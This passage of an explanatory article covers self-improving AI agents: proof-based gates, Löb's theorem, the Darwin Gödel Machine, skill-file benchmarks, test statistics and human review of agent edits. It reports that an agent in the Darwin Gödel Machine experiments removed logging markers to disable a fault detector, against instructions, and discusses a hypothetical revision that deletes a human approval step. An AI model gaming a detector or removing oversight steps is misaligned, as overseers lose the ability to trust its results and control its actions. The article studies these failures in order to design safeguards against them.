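The machine would also need axioms about things that nobody can state precisely, such as which columns colleagues will add next year. Schmidhuber acknowledges that even with unlimited computing power, it must ignore any improvement it can't prove, but he replies that humans can't do much either if no proof exists. That seems hasty, since people often adopt changes on good evidence without a proof.

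A gate that accepts only proven improvements may miss many real ones. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that, in a simple formal setting, any such gate misses infinitely many. To prove that a new program is better, the gate has to prove that the old one fails. Some programs fail by running forever without an answer, and no fixed proof system can prove this in every case where it is true.

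### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Suppose a system wants to hand over to a successor that uses the same proof system, S, and takes an action only when S proves that the action is safe. It would be convenient to accept the successor on the general ground that whatever S proves is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. It applies to any formal system S that includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list:

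> If S proves "if S proves A, then A is true", then S proves A.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

1. Suppose S proves "if S proves A, then A is true".
2. Add to S the assumption that A is false. The enlarged system can now prove that S doesn't prove A.
3. S proves A exactly when adding "A is false" to S produces a contradiction. So the enlarged system has in effect proved its own consistency.
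4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. S therefore proves A.

Let A be "this action is safe". The old system can prove that its successor will take the action only if S proves A. To conclude that the action is safe, it also needs the statement "if S proves A, then A is true". By Löb's theorem, S can prove that statement only if it already proves A, so the old system would itself have to prove that each action is safe. It also can't adopt the principle for all statements at once, because that would include the false statement 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem S would then prove 0 = 1.

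Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem for self-modifying AI in 2013. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) illustrates it with a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems. The machine may perform an action once it has verified a sentence A, and the assistant reports that it has proved A in their shared system. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in that system, but it can conclude only that A is provable. Before it can act, it has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

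Researchers have proposed several ways round the problem, each with a cost.

- **Give the successor a weaker proof system.** A system can prove that a sufficiently weaker one is consistent. But as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out, every new generation would then be able to prove less than the one before.
- **Change the conditions for acting.** The designer could let the machine act whenever it knows that A is provable, without having proved A. This handles the assistant, but Weaver shows that other cases remain. For example, the machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half, and so still have no permission to act.
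- **Replace truth with a weaker notion.** Weaver adds the idea that a sentence is "assertible", meaning that there is a perfect justification for it. His system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. It avoids contradiction partly because it has no general rule for concluding that an assertible sentence is true, so the designer has to accept assertibility as good enough for action.
- **Change the logic of belief.** *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. It proposes two that avoid this.
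- **Use probabilities.** Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he didn't show that such agents would keep their properties when they modify themselves. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

The office's check on revision A covers one rule and a finite set of paths, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it. The theorem matters when a system tries to approve in advance everything that a new checker will ever accept. The office could instead require a new checker to supply a proof with each verdict, and verify the proof with a small program that nobody changes. This is Weaver's line-by-line check. Checking a proof is usually much less work than finding it, though a very long proof can still be impractical to check.

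### Tests in place of proofs

In practice, most changes to an AI system cannot be proved to be improvements. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool ought to help, but it may confuse the agent if it was designed for a different set-up. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) therefore requires evidence from tests instead of the proof that Schmidhuber required.

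The DGM starts with a single coding agent, built around a language model whose weights stay fixed. It then repeats four steps.

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature, and writes the feature into its own code.
3. The system tests the resulting agent on programming tasks.
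4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

An agent's test score therefore affects how often it produces offspring, but a low score doesn't rule it out as a parent. This makes sense for a search, because some changes help only after later ones are made. The lineage of the best agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents. An office couldn't choose its weekly report procedure this way, because it needs one that works now.

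After 80 rounds, the DGM's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. Its score on the full set of Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, which overstated its general ability. The DGM also outperformed a version whose reviser never changed and a version without an archive.

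The gains carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the final agent solved 59.5%. Many of the changes were ordinary engineering, such as letting the agent edit part of a file without rewriting all of it. Others had the agent attempt a task several times and select the best result, so some of the improvement came from using more computation on each task.

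In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to reduce a fault in which the model claimed to have run a tool when it hadn't. A hidden program detected the fault using markers that the agent's code added to its logs. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by making real improvements. Another disabled the detector by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and got a perfect score without fixing the fault. Such gaming was more common when the agents could see the detector's code.

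A static check might have stopped this edit, because "every use of a tool writes a marker" is a simple rule about the agent's code, much like "never send without approval". Such rules can protect the parts of the program that a test score depends on, even though the score itself measures results that are hard to express as rules. Someone still has to identify those parts before the search finds them.

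Later systems have changed how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, for example, judges an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's developers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing this measure exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. No real system has that knowledge, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the measure as a guide that approximates the ideal.

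Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made more of the reviser editable. In the original DGM, a fixed, human-written component decided what each agent should improve. A hyperagent combines the program that does the task with the program that revises it, and can rewrite both. When hyperagents predicted whether conferences would accept research papers, their median score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an existing system. The starting score exaggerates the gain, because the first agent scored 0 only for giving its answers in the wrong format. A version of the DGM that people had adapted to the task scored 0.590, which wasn't significantly different from the hyperagents' score.

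There is better evidence that the revisers themselves improved. The researchers took revisers that had developed on paper review and robotics and gave them a new task, grading solutions to mathematics problems. These revisers produced much better graders than the original reviser, which made almost no progress in 50 attempts. Throughout the main experiments, however, the hyperagents could rewrite their reviser but not the tests or the method of choosing which agents to develop further.

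### What an automatic gate can't guarantee

Moser and colleagues prove that no admission gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else if it has to work for all programs and always reach a verdict. A candidate program could contain a copy of the gate and run it on its own code. If the program then gives a wrong answer when the gate accepts it and the right answer when the gate rejects it, the gate's verdict is mistaken in both cases.

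Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is close to Rice's theorem, but they extend it to a gate that only has to find one improvement among several proposals. Letting the gate decide partly at random doesn't help, even if the office accepts an error rate of up to one in three. Keeping the gate's code secret makes a candidate that defeats it harder to build, but such a candidate still exists. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that any particular gate works badly. They also don't apply to a gate that consults a person.

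The guarantee becomes possible again with a time limit on each test and a fixed number of proposals. The gate can then simply try every proposal, and a candidate that runs the whole gate inside itself will exceed the time limit. But the guarantee now covers only the score that the gate measures. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while the true score falls. With ten tasks, it looks like this:

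| Updates accepted | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too late to count | Not solved | All solved (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow solution fast and breaks another. The gate accepts all five updates because it counts a solution that arrives after the time limit as no solution. Revision B similarly gains speed by dropping a step that sometimes takes longer than the office's one-hour limit. Repeating the tests with more time reveals the losses in the table, so Moser and colleagues recommend short tests for each update and an occasional evaluation with a much longer limit.

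## Testing whether revised procedures work better

A static check can reject revision B, but the office needs trials to find out how often revision A recognises personal data in unfamiliar columns. It can run them on the copy of the system it uses for diagnosis, with a stand-in for the partner.

### An admission gate for the weekly report

An admission gate is the test a revision must pass before it replaces the old procedure. The reviser wrote A after seeing the table with the "contact" column, so success on that table is weak evidence that A works. The gate should use held-out tasks, which the reviser hasn't seen. For the weekly report, these could be tables with columns such as "mobile", "job title" and "region".

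The gate should also rerun tasks on which the old procedure succeeded, to catch regressions such as A removing figures the partner needs.

Finally, the office should keep each earlier version along with its test results. Someone can then restore the old step 2 if A causes trouble in March, and the office can run both versions on the same tables.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose A handles 50 test tables without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

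(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 50 runs, p is about 5.8%, so a procedure that fails once every 17 weeks could plausibly have passed this test. A single failure among the 50 runs would raise the bound to about 9%. Lowering it to 1% would take 299 clean runs, or almost six years of weekly reports, so the office would have to make up most of the test tables. The bound would then apply only to tables like those. If all 299 tables had the same familiar columns, they would provide almost no evidence about how A handles new columns.

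Choosing the revision with the highest test score also tends to overstate how well it works. Suppose the reviser proposes three revisions that each succeed on half of all difficult tables, and the office tests each on 20. The best score will average about 59%, because the office picks whichever revision was luckiest. With ten equally good revisions, it will average about 67%. The winner will still succeed on only 50% of new tables. SkillRevise, which keeps the highest-scoring of up to four versions, is open to the same error. Testing the winner again on tables that weren't used to choose it corrects this.

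Real improvements can also go unnoticed. If a revision raises the true success rate from 50% to 60% and the office tries each version on a different set of 20 tables, the new version will do no better than the old one nearly a third of the time. Running both versions on the same tables makes the comparison more precise, because some tables are hard for both.

Rerunning old successes can also lead a gate to reject a revision that is no worse than the old procedure. Suppose the old procedure succeeds 95% of the time on any table, and the office collects 40 tables that it handled correctly. A gate that rejects any revision that fails on even one of them would reject the unchanged old procedure 87% of the time. A fairer gate would run both versions on these tables several times and reject the revision only if it did clearly worse.

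### Procedures that agents write for themselves

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skill files help agents on 87 tasks in eight fields, from office work to cybersecurity. Each agent attempted each task three times with skills and three times without, and a fixed program graded the attempts. Skills that people had written and selected raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness. The gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

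For three of these combinations, the researchers also had agents write their own skills. An agent read the task and wrote a skill without trying to solve the task. The same model then attempted the task in a new session with only that skill. The last two columns of this table show the change in percentage points compared with no skill.

| Set-up | Success with no skill | Skill written by the agent | Skill curated by people |
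|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | −8.1 | +18.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | −11.3 | +19.7 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | −11.5 | +24.8 |

Li and colleagues examined the traces and found several reasons for the losses. Some skills contained confidently worded instructions that were wrong. Some agents never discovered the skill, and writing it sometimes interfered with the task. In Claude Code, the two sessions shared a workspace, so files from the writing session could affect the later attempt.

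An earlier version of the benchmark produced a much smaller loss. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 review of research on skills, reports that self-written skills lowered success by 1.3 points and curated ones raised it by 16.2. The benchmark's tasks have changed since then, so the larger loss doesn't necessarily mean that agents have become worse at writing skills.

The gains from curated skills are probably larger than an office should expect from skills it finds online, because the researchers chose skills from the top quarter for quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also didn't test whether the same amount of irrelevant text would have helped.

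### Giving the author feedback

The agents that wrote these skills never found out whether their advice worked. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, describe an optimiser that does get this feedback. It is a language-model agent that starts with a generic skill containing no advice about the task and improves it in a loop:

1. It has another agent attempt training tasks with the current skill, then reads the traces.
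2. It compares what the agent did with the tasks' tests and reference solutions, which it can also read.
3. It writes one or two revisions and records, for each, what should improve and what result would prove the idea wrong.
4. It gets a score for each revision on a separate set of validation tasks.
5. It sends each revision to a reviewer, which is another agent that can't see its earlier reasoning. The reviewer rejects revisions that change nothing important, that the agent never opened, or that are unusable.
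6. It chooses a version to keep or develop further, with a limit of four revisions per skill.

An agent that had to export the parts of a 3D model failed every test run with the generic skill. A training run showed that all 60 individual parts were correct but a file combining several of them was not. The optimiser compared the agent's code with the code behind the reference answer and found mistakes in how the agent grouped and positioned the parts. It added a script to the skill that grouped and positioned them correctly, and the agent then passed all five test runs. Someone writing the skill from the task description alone would have had little chance of anticipating these mistakes.

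Tao and colleagues tested the method on 83 SkillsBench tasks, with GPT-6 Luna performing the tasks and also acting as the optimiser.

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written once by the agent | 42.9% |
| Written once with skill-creator, an Anthropic tool | 48.0% |
| Curated by people | 56.4% |
| Optimised, using the original instructions for the optimiser | 55.9% |
| Optimised, using instructions the optimiser had revised | 60.7% |

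The last row comes from a further loop, in which Tao and colleagues had the optimiser revise its own instructions, which are also a skill file. They scored each version by how much it improved other skills. One change made the admission rule stricter. The original instructions favoured a revision that tied with its parent if it addressed a diagnosed failure, while the new ones let a tied revision win only if a trace showed progress on that failure. As a result, the optimiser chose 54% of tied revisions, down from 83%. The researchers credit stricter rules of this kind with the improvement from 55.9% to 60.7%, but they didn't test this rule separately from the other changes.

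The same model wrote skills that were slightly worse than having none when it worked without feedback, but much better than having none when it could learn from results. Feedback most likely explains the difference, although the optimiser also had several attempts at each skill.

The comparison with human-curated skills is less fair. People wrote those skills for general use, without seeing the benchmark's tests, and might have done better with the same feedback. Tao and colleagues don't explain how the training tasks differ from the 83 test tasks. If the two are very similar, the optimiser may have learned what particular tests require as well as better ways of working. The study also counts any score above zero as a success, so some successes may be partial.

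The lead over curated skills depends heavily on mathematics, where success was 92% with optimised skills and 40% with curated ones. Without the five mathematics tasks, the overall lead would shrink from 4.3 points to a little over one. On the 14 office tasks, both kinds of skill scored 70.0%, compared with 68.6% for no skill.

### An audit of the benchmark

A benchmark's tests can be wrong or incomplete. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) examines SkillsBench's code and 7,554 of its published runs, some with curated skills and some without.

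In three tasks, passing depended on a requirement that was in the skill but missing from the task description. One task was to calculate the distance from an earthquake to the edge of a tectonic plate. Three methods gave 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 kilometres, and the grader accepted only the middle answer because the reference solution used a particular map projection, which the skill specified. In another task, the grader rejected correct spreadsheet formulas if the file didn't also contain their calculated values.

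Zhang and Long confirmed these two cases by running the graders, and found the third, about flood records, by reading the code. Skills raised success on the three tasks by 74.6 points on average, compared with 18.7 points overall. Without these tasks, the overall gain is still 16.1 points. The skills for these tasks also contained useful general advice, and the audit doesn't determine how much of the 74.6 points came from revealing the grader's requirements. An optimiser that can read tests could learn the same kind of requirement, whether or not it matters to anyone who needs the work done.

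The audit also found leftover placeholder folders among the skills for four tasks, including files with text such as "TODO: Implement actual functionality". They did no detectable harm, presumably because agents rarely opened them. The OpenHands harness created a larger problem for comparisons because it usually listed 48 built-in skills alongside those for the task. It also listed these built-in skills in four of the six runs without task skills that the benchmark's maintainers examined, so agents in "no skill" runs sometimes had skills available.

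### Were the losses real?

Li and colleagues report that curated skills lowered success on 13 of the 87 tasks. Zhang and Long analysed a slightly different set of runs and found losses on 17 tasks, none of them statistically significant after correction for testing many tasks at once, and significant gains on 26. Results for single tasks were extremely noisy. On a task about clustering images of clouds on Mars, the skill seemed to raise success by 38.1 points in one batch of runs and lower it by 28.2 in another, although its files were the same.

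These results don't show that the skills were harmless. Zhang and Long roughly estimate that three runs per condition with 18 combinations of model and harness would reliably detect only losses of more than about 24 points on a task. Ten runs per condition would lower the threshold to about 13 points.

A further test suggests that some of the losses were real but that the raw figures greatly exaggerated them. The researchers used some of the runs to pick out the combinations of agent and task in which the skill appeared to do harm, and held back the rest. For these combinations, success with the skill was 56.2 points lower in the runs used for selection, but only 9.9 points lower in the held-back runs.

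An office might respond to such losses by using a skill only when the agent does badly without one. Zhang and Long tried this, using the skill only if the agent had scored below 80% on its own.

| How they evaluated the rule | Apparent gain over always using the skill |
|---|---|
| On the same runs that determined when to use the skill | 2.9 points |
| On the same runs, after shuffling the "skill" and "no skill" labels | 4.5 points |
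| On held-back runs | 0.1 points |

Shuffling the labels removes any real effect of the skills, so the 4.5 points must come from the method of evaluation. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success with or without a skill. It will pass all three runs without the skill about 34% of the time. When it does, the rule leaves the skill out and the agent scores 100%, although its true success rate is still 70%.

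An admission gate has the same flaw if it uses the same runs both to choose a version and to estimate how good it is. The office can check for this by randomly swapping the labels "old" and "new" in its test results and applying the gate to the shuffled data. If the admitted versions still seem better than the ones they replace, at least part of the apparent improvement in the real data is spurious.

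### How a relevant procedure causes a failure

Success rates don't show how a skill harms an agent's performance. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* collects 307 cases in which a skill appeared to cause a failure or a large increase in cost. To find them, the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks with different skills and with none. They looked for tasks that the agent failed with one skill but passed with another or none, and for tasks that it passed both times but at very different cost. They then examined the traces.

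The skill was plainly unsuitable for the task in only two of the 125 failures. In the others, a relevant skill misled the agent about a detail.

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent did something the task required, but did it incorrectly | 46 |
| The agent left out something the task required | 36 |
| The agent put its work in the wrong place | 24 |
| The agent relied on software or settings that differed from the grader's | 13 |
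| Elaborate instructions kept the agent from finishing | 4 |
| The skill didn't suit the task | 2 |

In one case, a task asked for net exports as a percentage of a country's economic output. With the skill, the agent calculated a plain ratio, so its figures were 100 times too small. In another, the task required several adjustable settings. The agent implemented the ones in the skill's example but left out the one the example didn't mention.

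In the other 182 cases, computing time and the amount of text processed both increased, and at least one of them more than doubled. Extra work caused 114 of these cases, including 67 in which the agent repeated tests or checks more than the task needed. Longer text in the model's context caused 46. These increases are a reason for a gate to measure computing time and text processed as well as success, but a reviser that tries to reduce either may not distinguish a redundant test from an approval like the one revision B deletes.

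These cases are useful as a list of things to test for, but they don't show how often skills cause harm, because the researchers searched for failures and compared single runs. If an agent has a 70% chance of passing a task with or without a given skill, 21% of paired runs will show a failure with the skill and a pass without it. Reading the traces presumably removed many of these chance differences, but it can't rule them all out. In 87 of the 125 failures, the comparison run used a different skill, so those cases don't show that using no skill would have been better.

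### Writing good revisions and benefiting from them

A revision that helps one executor may do nothing for another. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* varied the reviser and the executor separately. First, the researchers had seven models revise skills and other instructions for the same three executors. On each of three benchmarks, the average improvements from the best and worst revisers differed by at most 3.1 points. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest improvement on SkillsBench, 3.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced 2.3. On one data-processing task, these two models wrote skills with essentially the same steps, and either skill led the executor to include a filter it had previously left out.

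The researchers scored every task before the reviser could learn from it, so these improvements are on tasks the reviser hadn't seen. They conclude that developers should spend their money on a better executor rather than a better reviser. That seems reasonable for these benchmarks, but the 3.1-point gap between revisers may matter more than it appears to, because the average improvement never exceeded 8.2 points on any benchmark.

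Executors differed far more. The researchers recorded how often each executor opened a skill on SkillsBench and had another model judge whether the executor then followed the skill's instructions.

| Executor | Opened a skill | Followed it after opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.6% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.1% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.7% | 75.7% |

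Multiplying the two columns gives the share of runs in which each model opened a skill and followed it, which was less than 4% for Qwen3-32B and 72% for Opus. Qwen3-32B sometimes identified the right skill but put the request to open it inside a longer command, which the software didn't recognise. Its adherence to instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1, also fell from 0.52 just after it opened a skill to 0.13 at the end of the run, while Opus's fell from 0.89 to 0.80.

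However, the strongest executors didn't gain the most from revisions. On software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B improved by 19.3 points, Qwen3-32B by 4.4 and Opus by 2.6. Opus had less room to improve because it already solved 74.2% of the tasks. Each gain is the largest from any of three revisers, so it is somewhat too high, for the same reason that the best of three equal revisions appears to score 59%.

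The office's gate should therefore record whether the agent opened the revised procedure and what it did afterwards, to distinguish a poor revision from one the agent ignored. If the agent passes without opening it, that result should not count as evidence that the revision works.

### Decline over many revisions

Even if each revision passes its test, the procedure library as a whole can get worse. Li's survey of changing skill libraries describes several ways this can happen. If a library stores all its skills in one undivided list, the right one can become harder to find as the list grows. Entries also go out of date when tasks, tools, models or safety requirements change. For example, if the partner later agrees to receive contact details, revision A will keep removing them.

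Revisers often respond to a failure by adding text, but SkillsBench provides some evidence against doing this indefinitely. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points from them, while tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. Short and standard-length skills raised success by about 20 points, but the most exhaustive ones raised it by only 0.7. The tasks with long or numerous skills may have differed in other ways, so these figures don't prove that shortening a skill would improve it. They are still a good reason for a reviser to try deleting and merging instructions, and for the gate to accept a shorter version that performs as well as the old one.

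A reviser that learns mainly from failures can also fit the procedure too closely to the latest ones. After the phone numbers went out, the reviser made step 2 remove more columns. Suppose the partner complains three weeks in a row that useful columns are missing. The reviser might loosen the test for personal data until the complaints stop, and the next file could contain phone numbers again. A gate that tested only recent failures would approve both changes. The office should therefore keep the "contact" table in its tests permanently, along with ordinary tables that have never caused trouble.

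Tests become less reliable as they are reused. If a reviser receives scores on the same 20 tables every month, its procedures will gradually come to suit those tables, even if it never sees their contents, because the gate keeps whatever happens to score well on them. The office needs to add new tables regularly and reserve some for occasional use.

Errors in the gate's decisions also accumulate. If a gate wrongly admits one harmful revision in 20, and the reviser proposes 20 harmful revisions over a few years, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. Small losses are even harder to catch, because a revision that lowers the true success rate from 90% to 88% will look no different from the old version in 50 runs. Ten such revisions in a row would bring the rate down to 70%, and comparing each version only with the one before it would probably miss the decline. The office could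 detect it by also running the original procedure on the current tests.

A stored score can also make a better revision look worse. If the current procedure was adopted after a lucky score of 59% but its true rate is 50%, a revision with a true rate of 55% will usually score below the stored 59%. Rerunning the current version for each comparison avoids this but requires more runs.

Li notes that benchmarks often report a library's final performance but not how it changed along the way. As a result, there is little evidence about how quickly real libraries decline or how much regular pruning helps. A final score can also hide a period when the library performed much worse, which would matter to an office that had been sending files to a partner the whole time.

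## Keeping people in charge of what the system rewrites

Suppose revision A has passed its checks and trials. A person still has to decide whether it should replace the old step 2. Written procedures should help with that decision, because the person can read the change before it affects anything.

### What an overseer can do with a written procedure

If the office had trained a network to prepare the report, an update would be a long list of changed numbers, and the manager could judge it only by running the new version. With a stored procedure, she can read a record like this one:

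```
Procedure:  weekly-report, version 8 (replaces version 7)

- 2. Remove the columns "name" and "email".
+ 2. Test every column for personal data, and remove any
+    column that contains it.

Reason:     the "contact" column contained phone numbers
Evidence:   trace of the rejected run; the partner's reply
Tests:      results on held-out tables and on old tables
Approval:   waiting
```

The lines that begin with a minus or plus sign are a diff, which lists only the text that differs between two versions, so the manager can see that steps 1, 3 and 4 have not changed. The rest of the record links the edit to its evidence. If the partner agrees next year to receive contact details, anyone who looks up the record will see that the reason for the edit no longer applies. The office can also restore version 7, or correct step 2 alone, without retraining a model.

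The record is only as reliable as its entries. *SKILLLENS* (Yan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for maintaining skill files that labels each piece of evidence as recorded by the software during a run, derived from such records, suggested by a language model, or unavailable. In the record above, the trace is a recording, but the reason may be a language model's suggestion, so the manager should compare that reason with the partner's reply.

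### Do reviewers catch bad edits?

Yan and colleagues tested SkillLens with 20 people who had experience with agents, skills or debugging. Ten used SkillLens, which links changes in performance to the relevant skills, cases and traces. The other ten used plain tables, raw records and a chat-based assistant. Everyone received the same eight versions of a web-search skill, along with each version's results on 100 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Each person had 40 minutes to choose a change to investigate, revise the skill, run it, and decide whether to keep the revision, change it further or roll it back.

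| Result | SkillLens | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the task | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Median time for those who finished | 26 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Got the top score for quality of evidence | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Highly confident that the evidence supported their explanation | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

SkillLens users also reported less mental effort and time pressure. But the tool raised their confidence far more than it improved the quality of their evidence, which is worrying in a tool for reviewers.

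After a successful rerun, SkillLens users checked whether other cases had improved or got worse before they kept a revision. Several people in the comparison group kept a revision because it fixed one case or a few, although a larger pattern of errors remained. This difference supports showing reviewers which cases got worse as well as which improved. The study doesn't establish how often reviewers catch bad edits, because the researchers planted none and participants were judging their own revisions. Yan and colleagues also caution that the results don't show that SkillLens led to better skills.

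The closest figures on how well people catch mistakes come from coding agents that ask permission to run commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Hyrax, a software blog, reports a more telling test, in which human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, but it is part of Anthropic's product, so Anthropic has an interest in that result.

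People may review an edit to a procedure more carefully than a command. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, though users may reject a plan simply because they want something else. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of changes give reviewers the most information, while most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on one line.

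A diff can still leave out changes that matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a routine-looking command but not what the script it ran would do. The weekly report's skill file has the same weakness because it calls `scripts/fetch.py`. If a reviser changes only that script, a diff of the skill file will be empty.

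None of this shows how often reviewers catch bad edits to procedures. The office could measure its own rate by occasionally adding known bad edits to the review queue, such as a version of revision B with a plausible reason attached, and counting how many its reviewers reject. It would need to block these test edits from taking effect if someone approves them.

### Who may edit what

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate for an agent's actions. The gate first blocks any action that a rule prohibits, then allows any that a rule marks as low-risk, and sends the rest to a person. The rules depend on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage it could do.

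The office could sort edits in a similar way. Anyone can undo an edit to a text file, so the rules should depend on whether the office can undo what the edited procedure does.

| Who decides | Parts of the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system alone, if the edit passes the admission gate | How the agent fetches the table | If the database is down, try again after ten minutes |
| A person | What the file contains, who receives it, when the procedure applies, and any attached code | Revision A |
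| The system may never edit these | The approval step, the logs, the verifier, the admission gate and these permissions | Revision B |

Revision B deletes the approval step, so the gate rejects it automatically and a tired manager can't approve it by mistake. The model checker also rejected it, but the gate's rule doesn't need a model of everything that can happen in the office.

The reviser can still report that approval requests time out, and a person can then add the guard that asks the deputy after an hour. The guard is probably a good idea, and letting the reviser add it would be faster. The office accepts the delay because a program can't reliably tell an edit that improves an approval step from one that weakens it.

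Revision A changes a file that the office can't take back after sending it, so a person needs to review the revision. The manager gets the diff, the partner's reply and the test results. A list of every test column that the old and new versions treat differently would also help her. If A removes "region" and the partner needs that column, she will find the problem faster in the list than by thinking about the phrase "personal data".

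Sorting edits by the lines they change can miss new ways of moving data. For example, a reviser could leave step 3 alone and add an instruction to step 2 that uploads the table to an outside formatting service. The gate should also compare what the whole procedure can do before and after an edit, and have a person review any edit that adds a new way to move data. The static check should then reject the edit if it lets an unapproved file leave the system.

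Separate edits can also cause harm in combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside that action. For example, one edit might make a procedure save a copy of the full table in a shared folder. A month later, an edit to a different procedure might make it copy that folder to the partner's server. Each edit looks harmless in a diff, so the reviewer also needs to know which other procedures use the same files.

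The office has to enforce these permissions outside the reviser, because the reviser may not follow an instruction to leave step 3 alone. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, one agent disabled a detector despite such an instruction. The office can store the approval step, the logs and the gate where the reviser's account has no write access.

### How the work of reviewing grows

If a system proposes n edits a week, a person has to review a share q of them, and each review takes t minutes, the weekly load is

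n × q × t minutes.

One procedure that changes once a month is easy to review. But if the office has 200 procedures that each change once a week, and 30% of the edits need a person, reviewers will have 60 edits a week. At ten minutes each, that is ten hours of work. At 26 minutes each, the median time people using SkillLens took to investigate and revise one change, it is 26 hours. Reviewing someone else's edit may take less time, but finding out how it interacts with other edits may take more. Sixty edits form 1,770 pairs, which is more than reviewers will check.

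Research on software suggests that reviewers don't always take on the extra work that AI-generated code creates. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which many AI-generated code changes received no review at all. When people got involved, they often steered the agent instead of judging its work independently. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

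Small differences in reviewers' attention then add up. Suppose three of the 60 weekly edits are harmful. Reviewers who catch 80% of them let through about 31 harmful edits a year, while reviewers who catch only 13.6%, the rate in the test with dangerous commands, let through about 135.

Before the office lets the system make a type of edit without review, it should check how earlier edits of that type worked out, not just how often they were approved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, warns that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with their work.

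Combining all changes to a procedure into one monthly proposal, for instance, could reduce the number of edits people have to review. Software can also direct reviewers' attention. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Rigby (2026) describes a tool that infers why a developer wanted a change, measures how far the agent's code departs from that intention, and ranks the parts that most need human scrutiny. In a trial, showing that measurement reduced misalignment in the code by a further 5.76 points. Rigby also reports that nobody has traced a defect to a self-reviewed change since the launch, but such defects can take a long time to surface.

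### How safeguards disappear

An agent can become less careful without anyone deleting a safeguard. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. They found it in agents that retrained their models, stored memories, built tools or rearranged their workflows.

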